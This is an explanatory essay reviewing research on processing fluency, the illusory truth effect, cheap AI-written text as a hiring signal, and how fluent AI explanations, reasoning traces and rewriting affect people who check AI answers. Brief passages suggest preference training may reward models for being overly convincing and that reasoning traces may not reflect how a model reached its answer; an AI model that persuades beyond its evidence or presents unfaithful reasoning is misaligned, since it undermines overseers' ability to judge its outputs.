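People can sometimes tell that a problem has a solution before they find it. The words "salt", "deep" and "foam" are all associated with "sea", whereas "dream", "ball" and "book" have no obvious associate in common. When people have a few seconds to judge whether three words share an associate, they do better than chance, even when they cannot name it. Topolinski and Fritz Strack proposed in 2009 that words with a common associate are slightly easier to process, that this ease produces a brief pleasant feeling, and that people use the feeling to judge whether the words belong together.

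Topolinski and Strack also showed how to mislead these intuitions. People were more likely to judge that three words belonged together, whether or not they did, when the words were printed more clearly, had been seen earlier or were pleasant. The experimenters could even reverse the usual result, so that people accepted unrelated words more often than related ones. The feeling of coherence then depended more on how the words were presented than on whether they were related.

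When real connections are rare, most of the connections a person accepts can be wrong even if their intuitions are better than chance. Suppose someone accepts 60% of the sets with a common associate and 40% of those without one. If half of all sets have an associate, 60% of the accepted sets will have one. If only one set in ten has an associate, the figure falls to 14%. Looking for patterns in a large body of unrelated facts is more like the second case.

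People also find it hard to recognise a problem that has no solution. Ackerman and Thompson cite work by Payne and Duggan in which people wasted time on impossible puzzles about pouring water between jars. Ackerman and Thompson also note that familiar material, which tends to raise people's confidence, can make their reasoning worse by bringing in their existing beliefs.

### Feeling that one understands

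In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. For a few of these, they wrote the most detailed step-by-step explanation they could and rated their understanding again. They reassessed their original understanding after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock, and once more after reading an expert's explanation.

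People rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it. They may have discovered gaps in their knowledge, or they may only have found writing hard and taken the difficulty as a sign of ignorance. But ratings did not fall in the same way when people described the plot of a film or a procedure such as baking biscuits, which also takes effort to write out. So people seem to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms in particular.

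Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Someone looking at a bicycle can see the pedals, chain and wheels, and may mistake what is visible for something they remember. People may also know roughly what each part does and mistake this for knowing how it works. They seldom have to give a full explanation, so they have few chances to discover that they can't. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, whereas people can usually tell whether they remember the name of a capital city.

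A feeling of understanding can also come from information that explains nothing. In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some versions added irrelevant neuroscience, such as a statement that brain scans showed activity in an area already known to be involved. People without expertise found the explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, especially if the explanations were circular. So did students taking a neuroscience course, but experts did not.

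Later work supports the persuasive effect of neuroscience text but not of brain images. In four experiments with 385 students, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found in 2015 that superfluous neuroscience made both good and circular explanations more appealing. Adding a brain image made no further difference, and more analytical thinkers were no less susceptible. Robert Michael and colleagues had already combined ten attempts to replicate an earlier finding that brain images make articles more persuasive, and found little or no effect. A meta-analysis by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a small but reliable influence overall, which was stronger for text than for images and stronger for how satisfied people felt than for decisions such as jury verdicts.

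Ease of reading does not explain this, because adding a sentence about brain circuits usually makes an explanation longer and more technical. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found a similar preference across several sciences for explanations that mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, even irrelevant ones. Such details may usually accompany a real mechanism, so people may take them as a sign that an explanation contains one.

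### Checking an argument by feel

An argument can seem convincing because each step appears to follow from the last. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that this appearance is a feeling. Shea starts from Paul Boghossian's example of an anxious person who thinks "I'm having so much fun" and then "but there's so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the second does not seem to follow from it. In ordinary reasoning, people have some sense that one thought follows from another.

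Perhaps they believe the conclusion follows from the premises. But if they need that belief, it seems to be another premise, so they then need a further belief that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on without end. Young children and animals also seem able to reason without a concept of "following". The opposite view is that an inference is just a flexible habit of moving from one thought to another, but this doesn't explain how a step that seems to make sense differs from the anxious person's leap.

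Shea therefore suggests a middle position, in which making an inference automatically produces a *feeling of reliability*, strong or weak. This feeling influences whether the person accepts the conclusion, how confident they are and whether they stop to think. It differs from the feeling of rightness, which concerns the conclusion rather than the inference, so a surprising conclusion may feel doubtful even when every step towards it felt reliable.

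On this account, the feeling comes partly from experience. A pattern of inference comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions or failed predictions, or if other people object to it. Shea argues that the feeling is therefore useful, because it makes people's habits of thought roughly match what has proved reliable. This is a hypothesis based on similar feelings in perception and memory. Experiments on reasoning have mostly measured confidence in conclusions, so there is little direct evidence of a separate feeling about each step.

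If Shea is right, an invalid inference can feel right and a valid one can fail to. Many people who have not studied logic accept this argument: if wood is less dense than water, it floats; wood floats; so wood is less dense than water. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises leave open that wood floats for some other reason. A student may also understand every line of a valid proof and still not see why one line follows from the one before. Even an assumption that feels obvious to most people can be false. One example is the assumption that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. There can be no set of all sets that are not members of themselves, because it would have to be a member of itself if it was not, and not be one if it was.

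A reader who judges each step of a long argument by whether it feels right is checking whether the step resembles inferences that haven't caused problems before. This works reasonably well in a familiar subject where mistakes soon become apparent. In an unfamiliar subject, the reader may have had no chance to learn which tempting steps are wrong. Agreement from other readers adds little evidence if they all learned to find the same steps convincing.

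Small error rates also compound over a long argument. Suppose 98% of the steps that feel reliable to a reader are sound, and errors at different steps are independent. Then an argument of 50 such steps has only a 36% chance of being sound throughout. For that chance to reach 95%, about 99.9% of the steps that feel reliable would have to be sound.

A reader who checks only the steps that feel wrong can still miss a bad one. Suppose one step in a 50-step argument is bad and has a 60% chance of feeling wrong, while each sound step has a 5% chance. On average, the reader will check two or three sound steps and find nothing wrong with them. They will miss the bad step 40% of the time, and may then be more confident in the argument than before because they have settled their other doubts.

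## Is ease of processing a reasonable guide to truth?

Relying on ease is reasonable where true claims are easier to process than false ones. Most experiments on the illusory truth effect remove this difference by repeating true and false statements equally often. They show that ease can mislead people, but not how often relying on it helps them outside the laboratory. That depends on the cue validity of ease, or how well it predicts truth, in what people ordinarily read and hear.

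### What an easy claim is worth as evidence

Suppose half of the claims a reader meets are true, and 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones read easily. Out of 200 claims, 70 are easy and true, and 40 are easy and false. An easy claim therefore has a 70 in 110 chance of being true, or 64%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula:

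P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

P(easy | true) is the share of true claims that read easily, and P(easy | false) is the share of false claims that do. Ease is evidence for a claim only if the first share is larger. In the table, the first share stays at 70% and the second varies.

| False claims that read easily | Chance that an easy claim is true | Chance that a hard claim is true | Correct decisions if the reader accepts only easy claims |
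|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 33% | 65% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% | 75% | 40% |

If true and false claims are equally easy to read, ease is no evidence of truth, but a reader used to trusting it will still feel 64% sure of an easy claim. If people who spread falsehoods make 90% of them easy to read, that reader will be 20 percentage points too confident in easy claims. They will also dismiss hard claims as probably false when three-quarters of them are true. The experience of reading would not alert them to the change, so they would have to find out which claims were true.

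### The case for trusting ease

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that people are usually justified in taking ease of processing as a sign of truth. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and they count a process as reliable if it does better than chance. On this view, people do not need to know why the process works. As an example, Reber and Unkelbach describe students who were asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both cities. The Germans picked the name they recognised, which worked because larger cities tend to appear more often in foreign newspapers.

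Reber and Unkelbach's argument about ease concerns only claims a person has met before. They assume that meeting a claim makes it easier to process by the same amount whether it is true or false. True and false claims are then equally likely to be easy to process, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that an easy claim is true equals the share of true claims among all those the person has met. If that share is above one half, an easy claim is more likely to be true than false.

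They illustrate this with a person who has encountered 100 claims, 90 of them true. The person judges 60% of the claims true, about the rate for repeated statements in one of Unkelbach's experiments. The person accepts 54 true claims and rejects 4 false ones, so 58% of the judgements are right.

This argument defends the beliefs better than it defends ease as a cue. If true and false claims are equally easy, ease cannot help anyone tell them apart, and the person in the example would be right 90% of the time by accepting everything. Ease becomes informative only if the comparison includes claims the person has never encountered. A reviewer of the paper made such a comparison, supposing that one in 1,000 possible statements is true and that a third of the true statements become easy, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement then has about a 25% chance of being true. Reber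 and Unkelbach use the calculation to show how much depends on which statements one counts. It also separates two questions that their standard combines, whether ease is evidence of truth and whether an easy statement is probably true. In the reviewer's example, ease makes a statement 250 times as likely to be true, which is very strong evidence, yet the statement is still probably false.

The argument also holds only if most of the claims people encounter are true. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has measured this directly, but they offer several reasons to expect it. There is one correct figure for a pyramid's height and any number of wrong ones, so people should encounter the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Speakers generally say what they believe. Encyclopaedias contain few errors, and a study of cancer information found inaccuracies in less than 2%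 of the material in both Wikipedia and a professional database.

Reber and Unkelbach concede that the first reason fails once a falsehood becomes popular. Encyclopaedias are unusually careful sources, so we can learn little from them about conversation or social media. Newer research gives some support to the idea that truth spreads better. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes four large experiments in which people found true messages more persuasive than false ones and were more likely to share them. If that also happens outside experiments, repeated claims would be true more often than claims people meet once, and ease of processing would be a better cue to truth than Reber and Unkelbach assumed.

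Accurate reports can still leave a false impression. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study from the 1970s in which stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide but received far less news coverage. Someone who judged the risks by how readily examples came to mind would wrongly think homicide the greater one. Advertisers and political campaigners can exploit this habit by repeating whatever suits them. Authoritarian governments can also keep true claims from becoming familiar. The argument gives no reason to disbelieve a claim just because it is new.

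### Do people adjust when most claims are false?

If people trust repetition because it usually accompanies truth, they should trust it less when a source is unreliable. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui formalized this idea in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In their model, a source makes a series of statements drawn from a pool of true and false ones, and a more credible source is more likely to pick a true statement each time. The listener starts with an estimate of a statement's plausibility and updates it according to how often the source repeats the statement.

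Suppose, as a simplification, that a source is twice as likely to make any particular true statement as any particular false one, and that it chooses each statement independently. Each time a listener hears a statement from this source, the odds that it is true double.

| Times heard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source favours true statements two to one | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Source favours neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
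| Source favours false statements two to one | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

In the first row, each repetition adds less than the one before, which is also the general pattern in the laboratory findings. Repetition helps only if the source sometimes makes mistakes, because a single statement from an infallible source would settle the matter. The source must also decide afresh what to say each time. A campaigner who has decided to use the same slogan at every rally adds no evidence by repeating it.

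The preregistered experiment in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested the model on 4,947 people. Participants saw 16 news headlines over three rounds and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group and four for the other. Everyone then rated their belief in a mix of old and new headlines on a 100-point scale. Repetition increased belief much less in the group that had seen mostly false headlines. Most people in that group showed no effect, and some seemed to believe headlines less when they had seen them before.

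The result for individuals is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each person rated only six repeated headlines, so chance alone would hide a small effect in many people. The average effects that Orchinik and colleagues report are small, ranging from 0.8 to 3.8 points.

The design also complicates the claim that people were adapting well. In both groups, half of the repeated headlines in the final list were true. Of the new headlines, 75% were true in the mostly true group and 25% in the mostly false group. Repetition was therefore a sign of falsehood in the mostly true group and a sign of truth in the mostly false group, but people trusted it more in the mostly true group. They seem to have judged the source as a whole and assumed that it repeated true headlines more often, which is the right strategy under the model. That assumption is sensible for an ordinary source but was wrong for this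 one.

A second study, with 2,484 people, used statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and asked participants whom they trusted. Trust in the source best predicted how much repetition raised belief. Orchinik's *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* suggests something similar about intuition in general, that people rely on it because they have adapted to the media around them.

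### Evidence that people do not adjust

Two other sources of evidence suggest otherwise. One is the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, in which the share of true statements in a study's material made no measurable difference to the effect of repetition. The estimated change from entirely false to entirely true material was −0.02 in standardised units (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.35). But the average effect is only 0.37, so this interval is too wide to settle the question. The shift in Orchinik and colleagues' experiment, from 25% to 75% true, covers half the range, and over that distance the effect could shrink by nearly half in mostly false material without contradicting the meta-analysis.

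Participants in those studies also had little chance to notice what proportion of the statements were true. Most of the studies used ambiguous trivia, so a mostly false list looked much like a mostly true one.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed 527 people 60 statements about invented brands. For one group, 20% of the statements were labelled as advertising and 60% as the results of scientific studies. For the other group, the proportions were reversed. The remaining 20% had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the old statements and 60 new ones, all without labels.

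Repetition made statements seem truer to the same extent in both groups. The labels on individual statements made no significant difference either, so people believed a repeated advertisement about as much as a repeated scientific finding. In a second experiment, 519 people judged the statements' truth when they first saw them, and so repetition had no significant effect. In that experiment, statements that had appeared as advertising seemed slightly less true than the other repeated ones.

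| | Orchinik and colleagues | Bell and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | True headlines: 75% or 25% | Advertising: 20% or 60% | True statements: 0% to 100% |
| How people could notice | Some headlines were implausible | Labels named the source | Usually they could not |
| Basis of comparison | Random assignment, 4,947 people | Random assignment, 527 and 519 people | Differences between studies, 339 effect sizes |

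The advertising experiment may have changed the reliability of the material too little. Suppose people expect 80% of the scientific statements, 50% of the advertisements and 65% of the unlabelled statements to be true. They would expect 71% of all statements to be true in the group with little advertising and 59% in the group with a lot. Both figures are above one half, so repetition would still be a reasonable sign of truth in either group. Bell and colleagues chose this moderate contrast because real websites mix advertising with other content. Their sample was also about a tenth the size of Orchinik and colleagues', so they could have missed a small difference.

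The results would therefore be consistent if people discount repetition only when they can tell that a source is mostly wrong. Other findings support this. Unkelbach reversed the effect of ease by training people on statements whose truth was obvious. Lee, Jung and Hwang found that, in a task that prompted people to evaluate truth, a run of false items made them more likely to judge the next item false and more accurate.

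*New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which repetition strongly increased belief in statements from someone who did not care whether they were true, but under the model, repetition by such a source should have no effect. People may discount what a liar says and still give an indifferent source the benefit of the doubt.

A direct test would use the same obscure statements throughout, but vary whether 25% or 75% of them are true and whether participants learn which ones. If people adjust when they can see that a source is unreliable, repetition should have a smaller effect only among those who learn that most of the statements are false. If the effect is just as large in that group, the habit is more rigid than Orchinik and colleagues believe.

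### When good writing becomes cheap

Clear, well-organised prose is easy to process even without repetition, and readers once had a separate reason to take it seriously. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can signal ability if it is easier for capable people than for others. His example was education, but writing may work similarly. If careful writing takes time and skill, it is some evidence that the writer has put in the time and has the skill. Readers lose that evidence when a tool can write well for anyone.

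Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for coding jobs with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it was tailored to the job. Before language models became common, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a more tailored one and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The table compares that period with jobs posted after March 2024.

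| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in five-star completions per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

In the later period, when workers used the platform's own AI tool, proposals that took longer had lower scores. The later sample contains only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a relationship between scores and job success as strong as the earlier one. Employers had evidently noticed a change, since they gave high scores less weight than before. But they still gave them some weight when the scores no longer predicted a good result, much like the reader who remains 64% sure of easy claims.

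Tailoring is not the same as ease of reading. Galdin and Silbert scored relevance and general writing quality separately, and in the earlier period employers showed no reliable preference for them. Employers valued signs that the worker had read the particular job description. The study is therefore good evidence that easily produced text can destroy a useful signal, but weaker evidence that polish was a useful signal.

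Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone, and employers could learn little about their ability from reputation scores and other visible details. The simulation removes the signal from proposals completely, but employers in the real market still paid some attention to it.

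*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same platform responded when it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones, and employers in general relied more on workers' reputations. The study found no change in overall hiring or job completion, although its data end five months after the launch.

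In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make writing more or less informative, depending on who gains most from it. Suppose half of all claims are true, and AI raises the share of true claims that read easily from 70% to 90%, but the share of false ones only from 40% to 45%. A claim that reads easily would then be 67% likely to be true, slightly more than before. In hiring, though, *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved the cover letters of lower-quality applicants most and made letters less informative. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using these models placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

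Unlike most readers, employers can check an applicant's past ratings, and they find out fairly soon whether the person they hired can do the job. Other readers may go on trusting polished text as if it were still hard to produce, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the "Fluency Trap" in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. When the 81 participants in their experiment had no information about the evidence behind a summary, they gave fabricated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the comparison does not show that polish was the reason people failed to tell them apart.

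## Does fluent AI output mislead the people who check it?

People who check AI answers usually overestimate how many are right, and they are only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations and polished rewriting can raise their confidence without making them better judges. Fluency is probably only part of the reason people overestimate the AI. They also defer to AI systems because they expect them to be right, and many put little effort into checking. In some tasks, though, explanations have helped people recover from the AI's mistakes.

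### Judging a model's answers

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and researchers can treat the probability of its chosen answer as the model's confidence. Chatbot users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

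People overestimated the models' accuracy, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability called resolution. In the table, resolution is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
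| Answers correct | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Resolution of the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Resolution of people's confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Suppose half of 100 answers are wrong and an overseer has time to look up 20. Picking 20 at random would catch 10 wrong answers on average. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal distributions with equal spread, looking up the 20 answers that people trusted least would catch about 12, and looking up the 20 with the lowest model confidence would catch about 16.

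The overestimation may be more reasonable than it looks. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so they probably included more hard ones than people usually ask. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time could be making a fair guess from experience and still be overconfident on these questions. But a harder set of questions would not explain the poor resolution.

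In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote explanations of three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Steyvers and colleagues found that length produced a response bias, since people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Resolution, which measures how well people could tell them apart, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

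Length differs from ease of reading, since 115 words take more work to read than nine. People may have assumed that longer output was backed by better reasons, much as irrelevant neuroscience makes a psychological explanation more satisfying. Steyvers and colleagues cite a trial by Goldberg and colleagues in which longer peer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained no more information.

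The stated confidence also strongly influenced people. They were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in one that began "I am sure". This could be useful if the wording matched the model's confidence. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. People's calibration and resolution both improved in those ratings.

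The improvement is simulated, because nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. Better judgements about the model's answers also did not make people's own answers more accurate, because most people lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they gave the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time on those questions. Matched wording could still help an overseer who can reject an answer or ask an expert.

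It isn't clear why a model's explanations convey so little of its confidence when that confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may be the cause, because people prefer detailed explanations and may reward a model for being too convincing. Another possibility is that once a model has stated an answer, the most likely text to follow is an argument for that answer.

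### Showing the reasoning

Many AI systems now show a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before or alongside its answer. Companies promote traces as transparency, but a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people solve problems and judge how well they did, in *Explaining Too Much?*. In their experiment, 559 people used an AI assistant to work on ten logical reasoning problems like those in the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

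One group saw only the assistant's answers. Another saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. A third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models got five out of ten right, so people who copied every answer would score five. Participants rated their confidence after each problem, and at the end they estimated how many they had solved.

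| | Answers only | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Resolution of confidence (chance = 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

All three groups scored above 5, so people corrected some of the assistant's mistakes. But they had little idea how well they had done, as the correlation between their estimated and actual scores was 0.10 or less in each group. Confidence was about 5 to 7 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and this gap did not differ significantly between formats.

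People who saw full traces overestimated their scores most because they solved fewer problems, not because they thought they had done better than the others. Their estimates were almost the same as those of people who saw only answers. Ratings of effort were similar in all three groups, so the traces did not feel like a burden.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the lower scores. First, the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, while the other groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning. The two models got the same number of problems right, but they may have written differently, or one may have made more tempting errors than the other. Second, only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people time to think for themselves. But participants could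 move on without opening the answer, and some may have misjudged which answer a long trace was leading to.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner, because both came from GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale and made the assistant more enjoyable to use. They did not raise scores, and the small rise in overestimation could easily be due to chance. People who saw summaries took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for those who saw only answers.

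Fernandes and colleagues think that traces make people overconfident by making the exchange feel fluent. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect occurs through another. People who saw traces rated the assistant as more interesting and exciting, and people who gave higher ratings overestimated their scores more. Once the analysis included these ratings, it found no reliable additional effect through trust.

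However, the researchers measured enjoyment, not fluency. They collected the ratings after people had finished all the problems, so people may have enjoyed the assistant more because they believed they had done well. Even if the path is causal, it accounts for only about 0.14 of the extra 0.70 problems by which the full-trace group overestimated its score compared with the answers-only group. The analysis is consistent with fluency contributing to the overestimation, but it doesn't show that it did.

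Participants' descriptions suggest that many did not examine the reasoning closely. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the assistant mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out an answer before comparing it with the assistant's. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces too long or confusing, and some asked the assistant to shorten them. People who said they monitored their thinking more carefully when using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

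Nobody in this experiment worked without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant contributed to overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews work by Fernandes and colleagues that compared people using a language model with a baseline for unaided performance. Using the model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. Weaker performers usually overestimate themselves more than stronger ones, but this pattern shrank or disappeared among people who used AI.

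### When explanations help

Cohen, Feng and Bloch describe a "Persuasion Paradox" in which fluent explanations make people more confident in AI and more reliant on it without reliably making them more accurate. They ran three studies using LSAT problems and Raven's matrices, which are visual puzzles where people work out which shape completes a pattern. The researchers revealed the AI's prediction and its explanation in stages to separate their effects.

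On the visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone. They also made people much less likely to recover when the AI was wrong. Showing the model's probabilities worked better, and so did a system that passed uncertain cases to people. On the logic problems, however, explanations from language models produced the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations written by experts.

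A possible reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a logic problem against the problem's text and find the step that fails. A verbal account of a visual pattern may be harder to check against the pattern. Cohen and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to whether the task depends on language or vision.

The logic result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which neither summaries nor full traces raised scores on similar problems. If explanations merely made people follow the AI more often, they would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and in that experiment the two cases were equally common. But following the AI more often can't explain why Cohen and colleagues' participants recovered from more errors. An explanation written for a reader may also expose a mistake more clearly than a raw trace does. Until someone compares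 both kinds of text on the same problems, with the same model, we shouldn't conclude that showing reasoning to users generally harms or helps them.

Koch describes another favourable result, by von Zahn and colleagues. Explanations that clearly showed how the model's reasoning differed from a person's own made people better at judging what they knew and deciding what to delegate. People can compare such an explanation with their own thinking, whereas a fluent justification may only encourage them to agree.

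### Adopting the answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a specific task to a tool such as a calculator, because a person who surrenders treats the AI's judgement as their own. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Some could consult a chatbot whenever they liked, but it had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. The chatbot used GPT-4o, according to longform.social's *A New Wharton Study on AI*.

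People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for right answers and got feedback after each question.

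These figures also show why deferring can be reasonable. If the two effects didn't depend on how often the chatbot was right, access to it would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that was right on 90% of questions would raise accuracy by about 21 points. People would still adopt some wrong answers they would have avoided alone, but the gains would outweigh the losses unless the errors were especially harmful.

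Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to remove this justification by using advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got nearly all of the study's questions wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a repeat that used pre-written wrong advice instead, the figures were 44% and 3%.

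In a later experiment with 812 people, access to advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often than the others, but having access to it still reduced the rate at which they declined to answer from 21% to 2%. The next experiment, with 843 people, included a reminder of the money before every question.

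| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

In this experiment, money made people decline more often, by a similar amount with and without AI advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected this increase, but they had also expected advice to weaken it. Money also made people with access to advice more accurate, probably because they relied on the advice less, but they were still right less often than people who had no AI.

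The tool was unreliable in the study, and Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people therefore could not have been sensibly delegating to it. But whether the decision was sensible depends on what participants could have known. Most people's experience of AI comes from questions that it answers well. Three newer models that the researchers also tried, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models had some reason to trust the advice, though perhaps not enough to stop saying "I don't know" almost entirely.

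### Text that AI has rewritten

AI can also change how credible a claim seems by rewriting someone else's text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this with a version of the telephone game, in which each player passes a message to the next. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and instructions to share the important parts with another AI agent. A final copy then wrote a version for a human reader.

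One set of texts made the same factual claims about artificial sweeteners and weight but ranged from extremely hedged ("remains speculative") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 before rewriting and were close to 4.4 afterward. In a separate survey, about 200 people read a hedged text and an assertive one, either both original or both rewritten. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

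| | Hedged, original | Hedged, rewritten | Assertive, original | Assertive, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

Rewriting made both texts seem more credible, although the evidence for their claims had not changed. It did not make people more willing to use sweeteners. Greater credibility may therefore have little influence on what people do, at least after reading a single short text.

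Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that readers may take polish as a sign of credibility. But the rewriting also changed how certain the claims sounded and what the texts contained. Readers had good reason to distrust an original that called a claim about diet a mathematical fact, and a more moderate version might have seemed more credible whatever the quality of its prose. The researchers would have needed a moderate text in clumsy prose to separate the effect of moderation from that of polish.

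Rewriting made other texts seem worse. Readers thought a rewritten account of a debate about data privacy presented the perspectives less fairly than the original (4.85 versus 5.90 out of 7), and they found rewritten personal posts less genuine. After reading a news article about a library renovation, people correctly answered 81% of factual questions if they had read the original and 42% if they had read the rewritten version. The rewriting had cut the article from about 195 words to 50 and removed many of the facts, and readers noticed that they had less information. The lower score therefore doesn't show that smooth prose interferes with memory.

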